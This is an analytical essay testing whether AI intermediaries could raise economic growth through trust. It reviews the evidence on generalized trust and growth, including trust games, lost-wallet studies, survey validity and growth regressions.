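# Trust, growth and AI intermediaries: what the causal evidence shows

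## What is claimed about AI, trust and growth?

Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Economists study it because countries where many people hold this belief are usually richer than countries where few do. Trust might plausibly help make them richer, because strangers who trust each other can do business with less checking. In recent years, several writers have extended this idea to AI intermediaries, which are AI systems that stand between two parties and verify, negotiate, monitor or report on behalf of one or both. Such systems might let people deal safely with strangers they would otherwise avoid. These writers reason that if trust makes countries richer, AI intermediaries should too.

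### Three versions of the claim

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the most careful version of the claim. It proposes standards under which AI systems would avoid statements that they should have recognized as probably false, and it lists economic growth among the benefits. It cites a 1997 study by Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer as evidence that trust promotes growth. In its account, a buyer who can easily find out whether a seller's statements are true spends less on verification, and more deals go through.

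They also raise the objection that someone who distrusts a company may equally distrust its assurance that it uses a truthful AI. They reply that a certification body could publish a list of companies whose systems it had tested, with penalties for any company that deployed a different system. They add that trust can grow from a small start, because a buyer who thinks a seller would not lie outright about which system it runs can use that system to rule out smaller lies. Business also depends on promises, so they would count a broken commitment as a falsehood unless something substantial and unpredictable had intervened.

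They offer no robust estimate of the size of the gain and reason by analogy, for instance with the finding that differences in generalized trust account for one fifth of the variation in income per person between countries. If the analogy is reasonable, they write, the gain could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more. But the one-fifth figure is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much richer a country would become if its people trusted more.

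A shorter version appears in the World Economic Forum's *Trust is the new currency in the AI agent economy*, a July 2025 article on AI agents, which are systems that carry out transactions and make decisions on their own. Citing the consulting firm Deloitte, the article says that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a country's people who trust others should add about half a percentage point to annual growth in income per person. Deloitte took the figure from one meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Half a point a year would leave a country about a tenth richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The article does not present this gain as certain, and it describes a pessimistic scenario of confusion and AI-assisted fraud alongside the optimistic one. However, the figure is for trust between people. The article treats trust in AI agents separately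 and gives no reason why the figure should apply to it.

Anish Bhave's essay for the Roots of Progress Institute, in a series that OpenAI funds, starts with how a shortage of trusted managers limits the growth of family firms. Bhave, whose family has run car-parts factories in western India for two generations, describes the industrial belt around Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar, formerly Aurangabad, where families run almost all of the hundreds of plants that supply carmakers. The rule of law is weak, so an owner who hands a plant to a stranger risks betrayal with no legal remedy. Owners therefore rely on brothers, sons and cousins, and a firm can expand only as fast as male relatives grow into managers. One owner told Bhave that his father's firm could expand only because he, the son, was old enough to oversee the building of a new plant. Families are also having fewer children, so fewer relatives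 can become managers.

Bhave's remedy is an "unfailingly loyal" AI supervisor. It would watch the production lines through cameras and sensors, track stock and orders, and distinguish a slack worker from a faulty machine. It could also report truthfully to customers, who now audit their suppliers every six months. To indicate the size of the gain, Bhave cites a randomized trial of management consulting in Indian firms, which involved no AI. Bhave also acknowledges obstacles. Constant surveillance could provoke workers and unions. A truthful supervisor would expose its own employer to penalties, because many older plants ignore the fire code and bribes, according to the people Bhave interviewed, cut the wait for official approvals by about two-thirds. Bhave expects adoption to depend on whom the AI ultimately answers to.

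A later proposal, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes trusted AI intermediaries that would check whether each side keeps a deal without revealing its secrets to the other. It lists higher productivity "across the board" among the benefits of better coordination. Governments have also taken an interest. Pentland (2026), in *Trusted AI*, reports that faculty at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are working out the details of a US-China agreement on trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. Pentland expects agents that work properly to be orders of magnitude more efficient than present arrangements. There is also a fear that huge numbers of legal agents could set off bank runs or bring down markets.

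### What "trust" refers to

Most of the evidence on trust and growth rests on a single survey question: "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted ..." *Most people can be trusted*, an entry in the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute's database, lists one answer for each half of the question and covers surveys from 1981 to 2022. A country's trust level is the share of respondents who say that most people can be trusted. Our World in Data's *Trust* puts that share above 60 percent in Norway and Sweden and below 10 percent in Colombia, Brazil and Peru. Ten points more trust, in Deloitte's sense, means that ten more people in every hundred give this answer.

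*Trust, Growth and Well-being* (Algan and Cahuc, 2013), a review of the economic research, uses a definition of trust from the sociologist James Coleman that concerns conduct rather than the opinions people give interviewers. On that definition, a person trusts by placing resources at someone else's disposal, with no legal commitment in return, expecting to benefit.

Trustworthiness is how likely a person or system is to do what others rely on it to do. People's trust often doesn't match it. For example, clients may trust a swindler, while people in a suspicious town may not trust an honest newcomer.

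AI-mediated trust is a willingness to deal with another party based on what an AI intermediary does or reports. For example, an Indian factory owner would show AI-mediated trust by letting a stranger run a plant because an AI system watches the stranger. The owner might still tell interviewers that you need to be very careful in dealing with people.

### The links between AI and welfare

The inference from AI intermediaries to a better-off society has four links, and each needs evidence of its own.

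- The AI raises trust. The natural test is an experiment in which some people deal with strangers through an AI intermediary and others deal without one. If the first group makes more deals, AI-mediated trust has gone up. Whether those people also come to think better of strangers in general is a further matter, and only a survey before and after would show it.
- The trust is warranted. This needs a record of how often the intermediary, and the parties it vouches for, did what others relied on them to do, above all when cheating would have paid. Evans and colleagues point to a practical snag: a user has no general way to check which program is running on someone else's computer without already trusting some part of that computer. They also warn that people who rely heavily on truthful AI could suffer large-scale harm from its occasional falsehoods.
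- More trust raises output. The evidence has to come from changes in trust that neither income nor some third factor brought about. Such changes are hard to find.
- More output raises welfare, meaning how well off people are in total, counting losses and costs that output figures leave out. The strain on a worker under constant camera surveillance is one such cost. Forethought warns that confidential intermediaries could also serve price-fixers, crime rings and people plotting a coup. What this link needs is an account of who gains, who loses and by how much.

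Weaknesses at each step of the argument compound. On Deloitte's figure, a system that raised generalized trust by two percentage points instead of ten would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, before any deduction for misplaced trust or hidden costs.

Bhave's supervisor depends only partly on this chain, because it could raise output through better records and fewer stoppages even if trust did not increase. Studies of trust and growth provide little evidence about such a gain, which would need evidence from factories.

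### Why trust might raise output

The theory that trust helps economies grow is older than the data on it. In 1972 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust". He thought it plausible that a lack of mutual confidence explained much of the world's economic backwardness. This was a conjecture, not a finding from a study of growth. It appears in "Gifts and Exchanges", which is largely a critical review of a book by Richard Titmuss, as AcaWiki's *Gifts and exchanges* notes.

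Algan and Cahuc argue that in a complex society nobody can write or enforce a contract that covers everything that might happen. They add that where people also lack informal rules, such as keeping one's word, some markets never form and people forgo exchanges that would have benefited both sides.

They model this as a small game. Two people can each invest a sum *I* in a joint venture. If both then behave honestly, each makes a net gain of *Y*. If one cheats, the cheat takes all the proceeds, for a net gain of 2*Y* + *I*, and the honest partner loses *I*. If both cheat, both lose *I*. No outsider can verify who cheated. A purely selfish player never does worse by cheating, so two selfish players foresee the loss and do not invest.

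Now suppose that a share *s* of the population finds cheating too unpleasant to consider, and that nobody can see who these people are. An honest person who invests can expect to gain

*sY* − (1 − *s*)*I*,

which is above zero only if *s* is greater than *I*/(*Y* + *I*). With a stake of 100 and an honest profit of 50, the threshold is two-thirds. Below it honest people stay out, and so do the cheats, who would meet only each other. Above it everyone invests.

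In this game trust does good because it matches the real share of trustworthy people. Now suppose that half the population is honest, but everyone believes that four-fifths are. Everyone invests, and honest people lose 25 each on average while cheats gain 50. Total output is still higher than if nobody had invested, but honest people are worse off and will withdraw once they learn the true odds. An AI system that made people more trusting without making anyone more honest could have this effect. Algan and Cahuc cite a European survey that fits this pattern, although its income data are imprecise. In it, people with moderate trust earn the most, and people who trust more than their fellow citizens' conduct justifies earn less because others deceive them more often.

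Cheaper contracting is the channel with the most explicit model. In *Trust and Growth* (Zak and Knack, 2001), savers must invest through randomly assigned brokers, and only the broker knows what the investment earned. Savers can investigate their brokers, but they lose wages while they do, so they keep checking until one more hour would recover only as much money as an hour's work would earn. Good courts, social disapproval of cheats and close social ties all limit cheating by brokers. Savers then spend less time checking and more time producing, and they keep more of their returns, which encourages them to save and so raises investment. If trust is very low, savings may be too small to sustain growth. Zak and Knack note that "checking" can also stand for writing contracts, since a handshake is enough with a trusted partner, but a suspect one calls for a contract that covers every contingency.

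In this model, an AI system that let savers check on brokers in almost no time could save the same hours as greater trust would, even if brokers stayed just as dishonest and savers just as suspicious. Evans and colleagues mean something close to this when they speak of trust in a "verification-driven sense". This hope is more modest, and perhaps more realistic, than hoping for a society in which people trust strangers.

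Trust matters in Bhave's factories because an owner who trusts plant managers can delegate decisions to them and open more plants. Without that trust, the owner must decide everything in person, and even a very efficient firm stays small. John Stuart Mill noticed the problem in 1848, writing that in some European countries the worst obstacle to large-scale business was the shortage of people fit to handle large sums of money. Algan and Cahuc describe a study of almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia in which firms with headquarters in high-trust regions delegated more.

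Investment and insurance need trust because one side pays now and the other only promises to pay later. Algan and Cahuc report on a randomized experiment in rural India, where farming households hesitated to buy cheap insurance against bad weather. When a microcredit agency that the households trusted recommended an instructor, the instructor's visits to explain the contract raised purchases by 36 percent. Without the recommendation, the visits had no significant effect. The households were relying on an intermediary with a record, which is closer to what an AI intermediary would offer than anything the survey question measures. It seems unlikely that they had changed their view of strangers in general.

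### Why a correlation is not enough

A plausible mechanism and a correlation do not prove that one thing causes another. Suppose a survey finds that dog owners are fitter than other people. Getting a dog could make a person fitter, because dogs need walks. But perhaps fit people are more likely to get dogs because they already enjoy walking. That would be reverse causality. Similarly, income may raise trust, because people with secure incomes can more easily risk trusting a stranger. Or perhaps people who live beside a park are more likely both to keep dogs and to exercise. The park would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both things and makes them correlate even if dogs do nothing for fitness. Good courts could be a confounder for trust and income, since they might make people richer and also make strangers safer to deal with.

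Economists write the problem as an equation. In the version that Algan and Cahuc use, a place's economic performance *Y* (no longer the profit in the game) is

*Y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*T* + *a*₂*X* + *e*,

where *T* is trust, *X* stands for everything else that the researcher has measured, such as schooling, and *e* for everything that nobody has measured. The number of interest is *a*₁, the effect of trust. Including *X* amounts to comparing dog owners with other people who live equally near a park. It works for confounders on the list. If something in *e* moves together with trust, however, the estimate of *a*₁ absorbs its influence, and more data of the same kind will not help.

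One solution is an instrument, a variable that shifts the supposed cause for reasons unconnected with the outcome. For example, some landlords in a town might allow dogs and others forbid them, with chance deciding which tenant gets which landlord. Say 40 in 100 tenants keep a dog where the landlord allows it, and 10 in 100 secretly keep one where the landlord does not. If tenants with permissive landlords score 3 points higher on a fitness test on average, the extra 30 dog owners per 100 tenants must account for the difference, so having a dog raises a tenant's score by 10 points (3 divided by 0.3). This calculation depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the landlord's rule affects fitness only through dogs. If buildings that allow dogs also tend to be near parks, some of the 10 points are due to the parks.

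No statistical test can fully establish the exclusion restriction, so researchers have to argue for it case by case. This is difficult with trust. Events from centuries ago may well have shaped how much people trust each other today, but as Algan and Cahuc concede, the same events may also have shaped schooling or enterprise, which affect income too.

With fixed effects, the researcher instead follows the same people for years and compares each person's fitness before and after getting a dog. This removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as temperament, build or a home beside the park, but not of other things that changed when the dog arrived. Someone who retired and bought a dog in the same month may be fitter because of the retirement. The comparison is also misleading if someone bought a dog after starting to feel fitter. For countries, fixed effects remove geography,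 legal tradition and every other constant difference, leaving only changes in trust over time. Those changes are small because average trust moves slowly and comparable surveys for many countries go back only to the early 1980s.

Researchers can also use these tools to test whether income raises trust. In *Does economic prosperity breed trust?*, Brückner (2015) describes work with Alberto Chong and Mark Gradstein that used six rounds of the World Values Survey, country fixed effects and an instrument based on oil. When the world price of oil rises, countries that export a lot of it grow richer for reasons unrelated to how much their citizens trust one another. They found that a one percent rise in national income raised the likelihood that a person was trusting by about one percentage point.

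That effect is too large to hold as a general rule. A country growing at 2 percent a year would gain about 40 points of trust in twenty years, but Algan and Cahuc find that average trust has changed little since the early 1980s. An oil boom may also affect trust in ways other than through income, for example through what the government does with the money. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and the direction alone is a problem for the claim about AI. Some of the difference in trust between Norway and Peru may be a result of Norway's wealth, and any estimate that leaves this out will overstate how much trust raises income.

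## What does the standard trust question measure?

The gap in trust between Norway and Peru is a difference in answers to one survey question, and respondents have nothing at stake when they answer. So it matters what people who say that "most people can be trusted" do differently from people who don't. Economists have looked for the difference mainly by watching survey respondents play a game for money and by handing thousands of "lost" wallets to strangers around the world.

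### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the trust game in 1995. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues ran a version of it at Harvard for *Measuring Trust* (2000). In their version, the sender starts with $15 and the recipient starts with nothing. The sender may pass any part of the $15 to the recipient, and the experimenter doubles the amount passed. The recipient then chooses how much to return, and the game ends.

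Suppose the sender passes $4. The recipient gets $8 and returns $1. The sender finishes with $12, $3 less than at the start, and the recipient finishes with $7. If the sender had passed all $15 and the recipient had returned half of the $30 received, each would have finished with $15.

A recipient who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who expects this passes nothing, and the pair lose the money that the experimenter would have added. Algan and Cahuc's joint venture has the same problem, but there either partner can cheat. In this game only the recipient can, so it separates trust from trustworthiness, which the survey question may mix up. The amount passed measures trust, because the sender has no guarantee of getting anything back. The share returned measures trustworthiness, because the recipient could keep all the money.

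### Survey answers and play

Glaeser and colleagues surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and 196 of them played the game three to four weeks later. Senders who had said that most people can be trusted passed only 22 cents more than senders who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also asked students how much they would value an envelope containing $10 and addressed to them if an assistant dropped it in a public place such as Harvard Square. Students who had given trusting answers valued it 20 cents more than the others, which could also be chance.

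Among recipients, however, the answers did predict behavior. Those who had said that most people can be trusted returned about 11 percentage points more of the money they held, or roughly $3 more if they held the full $30. Asking people whether they trust others therefore seems to reveal whether they are trustworthy themselves. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to overestimate how much others resemble them, so an honest person asked about "most people" imagines honest people.

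The null result for senders is weaker than it looks. Seventy-one percent of senders passed the full $15, which left little variation for a survey answer to predict. The margin of error on the 22 cents was also about $2 in either direction. Some more specific questions predicted the amount passed better. Students who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" passed $2.21 more, and the link appeared only when the two players were strangers. This could be luck, since the researchers tried twelve attitude measures and only two predicted the amount passed. But both were about strangers, and both also predicted how much students valued the envelopes.

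Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, ran the game with 864 members of a microcredit organization in Ayacucho, Peru, which lends to groups of about 30 poor women. Each player received three coins, at a time when a poor trader might earn four to eight such coins a day. The first player could pass up to three coins, the administrator doubled them, and the second player could return any number. Players who passed coins lost money on average, getting back 0.89 coins if they passed one and 2.53 if they passed three. Karlan's survey measure combined the trust question with questions about whether people are fair and helpful. As at Harvard, it predicted how much players returned, though only weakly, and did not predict how much they passed.

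Karlan then followed the women's loans for a year. Players who had returned half the coins they received were 7.4 percentage points less likely to default than players who had returned a quarter. Women whose survey answers showed more trust in society in general also defaulted less. So both the game and the survey questions measured something related to whether people repay their debts.

The first players' behavior is harder to interpret. Members' savings served as collateral for the whole group's loans, so a woman who saved was trusting her peers to repay. Yet women who had passed more coins saved less and were more likely to leave the program because of default or discipline. Many players said "Voy a jugar" ("I am going to play") as they handed over their coins, and Karlan suspects that they were partly gambling. But they also passed more to partners who lived nearby or attended the same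 small church, which looks more like trust. If the amount passed partly reflects a taste for risk, a survey question could measure trust without predicting that amount, but the survey answers did not predict saving either.

Other researchers have found that survey answers do predict trusting behavior. In *Trust Doesn't Explain Regional U.S. Economic Development*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Nowrasteh and Forrester (2019) acknowledge a 2002 study by Ernst Fehr and colleagues as an exception to the usual null result. Fehr's team used a representative sample of Germans, who differ from one another more than Harvard students do, which makes a real link easier to detect. Nowrasteh and Forrester also cite American research in which the answers predicted how white participants played but not how Black participants did.

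The Global Preferences Survey asks people how well the statement "I assume that people have only the best intentions" describes them. Its designers chose this item because it predicted how much senders passed in trust games. The standard question has no such record, and it can also mislead when used to compare countries. In one comparison that Nowrasteh and Forrester cite, 74 percent of Swedes and 41 percent of Tanzanians said that most people can be trusted, but the two groups behaved very similarly in the trust game.

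### Lost wallets

Games played by students or borrowers provide little evidence about differences between countries. The best evidence comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), in which research assistants turned in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would walk up to the front desk of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, say they had found the wallet in the street, ask the employee to take care of it, and leave. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a grocery list and business cards showing the supposed owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

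On average, employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, employees also received wallets with $94.15 and reported 72 percent of them. Cohn and colleagues attribute the pattern to concern for the owner and to a dislike of feeling like a thief, which grows with the sum. The differences between countries matter more for the survey question. National reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent, and countries ranked in nearly the same order whether or not the wallets held money.

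*What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) compared these rates with survey answers. Answers to the standard trust question, available for 39 of the 40 countries, tracked reporting rates well, with a correlation of about 0.6. A country one standard deviation higher in survey trust had a reporting rate 9.5 percentage points higher. A question about whether a stranger would return a small lost item, which closely matches the experiment, did only slightly better, with a difference of 10.65 points.

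The Global Preferences Survey item, which its designers chose because it was linked to trusting behavior, had no detectable relationship with whether wallets were returned. This fits the results from Harvard and Peru. Returning a wallet is an honest act toward a stranger, much like returning money in the trust game, and the standard question seems to track honest conduct better than willingness to risk trusting someone.

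When Tannenbaum and colleagues used survey trust alone to predict income per person, the association was strong. When they added wallet reporting rates, it fell by more than half, and the association between survey trust and productivity almost disappeared. These are correlations, and the researchers make no causal claim. But the results raise the possibility that a good part of what economists call the benefit of trust is really the benefit of living among people who don't cheat.

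The wallet test also has weaknesses. The employees all worked at front desks in large cities, although the results were similar when the researchers restricted the survey data to employed people in such cities. The test's reliance on email is a more serious problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and found similar email rates, but recovered far more wallets than those rates would suggest, because many employees had kept the wallet safe without writing to anyone. *Randomized studies in China* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese participants were more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their belongings. Some of the gap between countries may therefore reflect differences in how people communicate.

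Nowrasteh and Forrester cite contrary evidence from studies in Chicago, where residents of diverse neighborhoods with low trust were no less likely than others to return lost letters or give CPR to strangers. The link between survey answers and honest conduct is clearer across countries than across neighborhoods.

### Where comparisons break down

Respondents in different countries do not all take "most people" to mean the same thing. A villager might think of the village, while a city dweller might think of a crowd on a train. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, estimated how wide a range of people respondents had in mind in 51 countries by relating answers to the standard question to answers about trust in specific groups, some close to the respondent and some not. In 41 of the countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's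 own circles, as economists would hope. But the range was considerably narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and adjusting for these differences changed some countries' ranks dramatically. The link with wealth complicates research on growth, because the same answer tends to express broader trust in a rich country than in a poor one.

The results of asking people directly are less reassuring. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked British respondents who had come to mind as they answered. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, report that 42 percent of those respondents had thought of people they knew, while only 22 percent had thought of people they did not know. They also tested other wordings on Americans and found that questions mentioning "strangers" come closest to measuring trust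 in unknown people. Surveys going back decades did not use that wording, however, and changing the question now will not correct their data.

The other half of the question has a different flaw, which is that "you need to be very careful" is not the opposite of "most people can be trusted". Someone might believe that 95 people in 100 are honest and still be very careful, because the other five could take everything. Nowrasteh and Forrester describe a 2003 study by Alan Miller and Tomoko Mitamura, who argued that this answer measures caution. When they asked about distrust separately, Americans and Japanese swapped places in the ranking. Caution also depends on what a person can afford to lose, so a higher income could raise measured trust without changing people's opinion of their neighbors.

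Some national scores also change more between surveys than trust itself plausibly could. Between one wave of the World Values Survey and the next, the share of Iranians who said that most people can be trusted fell from 65.3 to 10.6 percent. By Deloitte's figure, a fall that large should cut Iran's annual growth by about 2.7 percentage points. The fall more likely reflects a change in how interviewers drew the sample or asked the questions than a real loss of trust, especially since Nowrasteh and Forrester report similar jumps in answers about happiness and the environment. They also found that results for Americans on the same trust question differed between the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, by almost 14 points in the early 1990s and by 7.2 points in 2005–2009.

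Errors like these distort fixed-effects studies the most, because those studies rely on changes over time. If true trust in a country changed by three points in a decade and the survey error was seven points, most of the recorded change would be noise. Random noise usually pulls an estimated effect toward zero, but a change in survey methods that coincides with a boom or a slump can bias it in either direction. The choice of survey wave also affects estimates of inherited trust.

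When survey waves from several decades are combined, the standard trust question seems to be a fair indicator of how honestly people in a country treat strangers. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined waves in this way, which averages out many of the odd results, and found that the answers predicted how often lost wallets were returned in 39 countries. Nowrasteh and Forrester therefore go too far in concluding that the findings of the whole trust literature deserve no confidence. The question is much less reliable for ranking countries with similar scores, tracking a country from one wave to the next, or identifying individuals who will take a risk on someone.

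### Would a verified deal change the answer?

Landesvatter and Bauer note that theorists describe trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The standard question specifies only A, the respondent; B is just "most people", and X is left out. An AI intermediary, by contrast, deals with a particular B and X, such as whether this seller will ship these goods.

If such a system were added to the trust game, the AI would hold the doubled money and send two-thirds of it back to the sender before releasing the rest to the recipient. A sender who passed all $15 would be certain to finish with $20, and the recipient would get $10. Any sender who understood the rule and wanted to make money would pass everything, even one who believed that most people can't be trusted. Trusting behavior, as the game measures it, would reach its maximum, but senders would have no reason to change their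 answers to the survey question about most people.

Enforcement is the important factor here. Glaeser and colleagues let half of their recipients make a non-binding promise to return at least as much as the sender had passed. Senders who were offered this promise did not pass noticeably more, and their recipients did not return a larger share on average.

Over many deals, an AI intermediary might indirectly change people's view of strangers. Harvard students who said they had once benefited from an anonymous stranger's generosity valued the dropped envelopes 88 cents more than other students did. Good experiences may make people more trusting, although trusting people may also notice or remember kindness more. But a deal that an AI has policed is weaker evidence about human nature than a returned wallet, because a cheat would have behaved well too, and users might reasonably credit the AI.

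An AI intermediary could therefore greatly increase trade between strangers even if the share of people who say that "most people can be trusted" did not change. Researchers who judged the system by that share would miss the gain, and economists could not use Deloitte's figure to predict it, because generalized trust would not have risen.

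## Do trusting countries grow faster, and which comes first?

In 1997, Knack and Keefer made the first well-known attempt to link survey answers about trust to growth, and most later researchers have used some version of their equation.

### The growth regression

In its simplest form the equation is

growth = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × trust + *b*₂ × initial income + *b*₃ × schooling + *b*₄ × price of investment + *e*,

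with one set of values for each country. Growth is the average yearly rise in income per person over a decade or more, in percent. Trust is the country's score on the standard survey question, in percent. Initial income is the logarithm of income per person at the start of the period. It belongs in the equation because poor countries can copy methods that rich ones already use, and so tend to grow faster if nothing else holds them back. A researcher who left it out would underrate trust, since most trusting countries were rich to begin with. The price of investment is the cost of machines and buildings compared with their cost elsewhere. Where they cost more, the same savings buy fewer of them. Everything else that affects growth goes into *e*.

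The key coefficient is *b*₁. If it is 0.06, a country with ten more trusting people in every hundred grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than one with the same initial income, schooling and investment prices.

### The early results

Roth (2024), in *Trust and Growth: The Global Evidence over 40 Years*, lists the main estimates in a common unit. Knack and Keefer compared 29 market economies between 1980 and 1992 and put *b*₁, the extra annual growth associated with one more percentage point of trust, at about 0.08 percentage points. Zak and Knack tested their model of savers and brokers on 41 countries, using data back to 1970, and got 0.06, so 15 more points of trust went with roughly one more point of growth a year. For comparison, the 75 countries in Roth's own data grew by an average of 1.65 percent a year.

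One problem is that some of the trust surveys were taken after the growth they were used to explain had begun. For eight of their 29 countries, Knack and Keefer used answers from the early 1990s to explain growth that had started in 1980. Zak and Knack used some surveys from the mid-1990s to explain growth that ended in 1992. Both pairs replied that a country's trust hardly changes, citing a correlation of 0.91 between countries' scores in the first two rounds of the World Values Survey. Roth objects that this correlation would be just as high if trust rose or fell everywhere at once. The correlation is also much lower in Latin America and Africa than among rich countries.

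Both pairs also used instruments for trust. Knack and Keefer used a measure of ethnic and linguistic groups and the number of law students, while Zak and Knack used the shares of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians in the population. The estimates barely changed, at 0.086 and 0.060. But the exclusion restriction probably doesn't hold, so this isn't good evidence against reverse causality. A country where many bright students go into law may grow more slowly because fewer of them become engineers, regardless of how much its people trust strangers. Religion has shaped schools and legal systems as well as trust.

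In 2004 Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and colleagues tested how much the two results depended on particular choices. They reran the regressions with many combinations of control variables, with other measures of schooling, and with and without the 12 countries Zak and Knack had added. Zak and Knack's result held up moderately to very well. Knack and Keefer's held up only in a limited sense, perhaps because a few unusual countries can determine the result when there are only 29 observations. Beugelsdijk and colleagues concluded that trust helps explain why some countries do better than others. But these checks show only that the correlation is stable, and it could still exist because growth raises trust.

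The link between trust and growth looked weaker when Niclas Berggren and colleagues tested it on 1990s growth in 63 countries. After they removed outliers, above all China, trust was statistically significant in only 10 percent of their 1,140 regressions, and its average coefficient was half what earlier researchers had reported.

### Where Deloitte's figure comes from

Deloitte's figure of half a point of growth for every ten points of trust corresponds to a *b*₁ of 0.05, a little below the early estimates. *The link between trust and economic prosperity* (Kalish, Wolf and Holdowsky) attributes the figure to a meta-analysis. The endnote cites *Trust and Total Factor Productivity* (Smith, 2020), which combines a systematic review of earlier studies with new estimates for Europe.

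Smith's own estimates concern differences in productivity levels between countries, not growth in income. Smith used development accounting, a method for explaining why some countries get more output than others from the same labor and capital. Hazledine (2021) cites Smith for the observation that economists have nearly always tried to link trust to short-term growth instead of to long-term differences in productivity and income.

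Over time, it matters a great deal whether trust raises the growth rate or only the level of productivity. If ten more points of trust added half a percentage point to annual growth, income would be about 13 percent higher after 25 years than without it (1.005²⁵ ≈ 1.13) and 65 percent higher after a century, and the gap would keep widening. If trust raises only the level, the country makes a one-time gain and then grows at its old rate.

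The growth regression implies something in between, because a country has less room for catch-up growth as it gets richer. Roth's preferred estimate of the coefficient on log income is −1.31. Combined with Deloitte's half a point, that would make the country 11 percent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, and 32 percent richer after a century, with the gain never exceeding about 46 percent. Deloitte's simple compounding is therefore roughly right for the first few decades, if the half point is right.

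Kalish and colleagues also calculate that if half of each country's people trusted others, annual growth would rise by 2.3 percentage points in Indonesia, 2.2 in Brazil and 0.7 in the United States. For Brazil, they put the gain at more than $40 billion in 2019 alone and call the required level of trust "attainable", since other countries have it.

Brazil would need a rise of more than 40 points to reach 50 percent trust. In Roth's data, which cover up to 35 years for each of 75 countries, the largest rise was 22 points, in Denmark. Only 12 of the countries gained ten points or more between their first and last observations. The calculation also assumes that trust causes the whole difference in growth that remains between more and less trusting countries after the usual controls.

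### Comparing a country with its own past

The estimates behind the half point compare one country with another. A researcher can instead compare a country with itself at different times, and the two methods can produce opposite results from the same data. Suppose country A has 60 percent trust and grows by 3 percent a year, while country B has 20 percent trust and grows by 1 percent. Over the next decade, trust rises by five points in both countries and growth slows by half a point in both. Higher trust then goes with faster growth when A is compared with B, but with slower growth when each country is compared with its own past. Other differences between A and B, such as better courts, could explain the first pattern, and other changes during the decade could explain the second.

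Researchers compare each country with itself over time by adding country fixed effects to the growth regression. They also add a constant for each period to absorb worldwide booms and slumps. The coefficient on trust then depends on whether a country grew faster than usual when its trust was higher than usual.

Roth (2009), in *Does Too Much Trust Hamper Economic Growth?*, used country fixed effects on 129 observations from 41 countries between 1980 and 2004 and found that when a country's trust rose, its growth tended to fall. Without six countries in transition from communism, growth rose with trust until about 30 percent of people were trusting, then fell as trust rose further.

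The 2024 study extends the data to 75 countries and 392 observations. Roth matched trust at the start of each five-year period with growth in the years that followed, which avoids using later opinions to explain earlier growth. A straight line through the data shows no clear relationship. Adding the square of trust to the equation gives

growth = 0.119 × trust − 0.00134 × trust² + the other terms.

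The first term adds the same amount to predicted growth for each extra point of trust. The second subtracts an amount that increases with each point, so above a trust level of 44.4 percent (0.119 divided by twice 0.00134), more trust lowers predicted growth.

On this estimate, the effect of more trust on growth varies with a country's level of trust. A rise of ten percentage points would add about 0.9 points to annual growth at Brazil's average level of 7 percent, add nothing in the United States, at 40 percent, and subtract 0.7 points in Denmark, at 66 percent. But Deloitte estimates that a similar rise would add 0.7 points in the United States.

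Roth suggests that very trusting societies may accumulate organized interest groups that resist reform, become complacent, or make it easier for like-minded people to collude. But the arch itself is fragile. Roth found it after dropping 31 countries with neither free markets nor democracy, four oil producers, and the pre-2005 observations from 17 countries in transition. The arch is not statistically significant when all 110 countries are included, or when Roth controls for openness to trade or for financial globalization. Its peak moves from 33 percent to 44 percent depending on the estimation method. Roth also filled gaps in the survey record by interpolating and extrapolating, so some of the recorded changes in trust are guesses.

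A more basic dispute is whether trust changes enough over time to reveal its effect on growth. Roth argues that it does, citing Greece, where trust fell from about 50 percent in 1985 to 10 percent in 2015. In the average country in Roth's data, however, the standard deviation of trust over time is only 3.8 points, smaller than the gaps Nowrasteh and Forrester found between two surveys of Americans. Survey error could therefore help explain why a linear model finds no effect, though it would not usually produce a negative effect or one that rises and then falls as trust increases.

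### Trust and productivity

Bjørnskov (2022), in *Social trust and patterns of growth*, takes the opposite side of this dispute. If a country's trust is nearly constant, country fixed effects absorb almost all of it and leave little but noise. Bjørnskov therefore left them out when studying 64 countries in five-year periods between 1977 and 2017. Both Bjørnskov and Roth analyze panels, meaning data on many countries at several dates, but Bjørnskov's results mostly reflect differences between trusting and distrustful countries, as Knack and Keefer's did.

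Bjørnskov asked where the extra growth comes from. An economy can grow because it adds machines, working hours or education, or because it gets more out of what it has. Bjørnskov subtracted each input's contribution from income growth and treated the remainder as productivity growth. Ten more points of trust was associated with about 1 percent more productivity over five years, or 0.2 percentage points a year. If that continued for 25 years, productivity would be about 5 percent higher, well below the 13 percent that Deloitte's figure implies for income.

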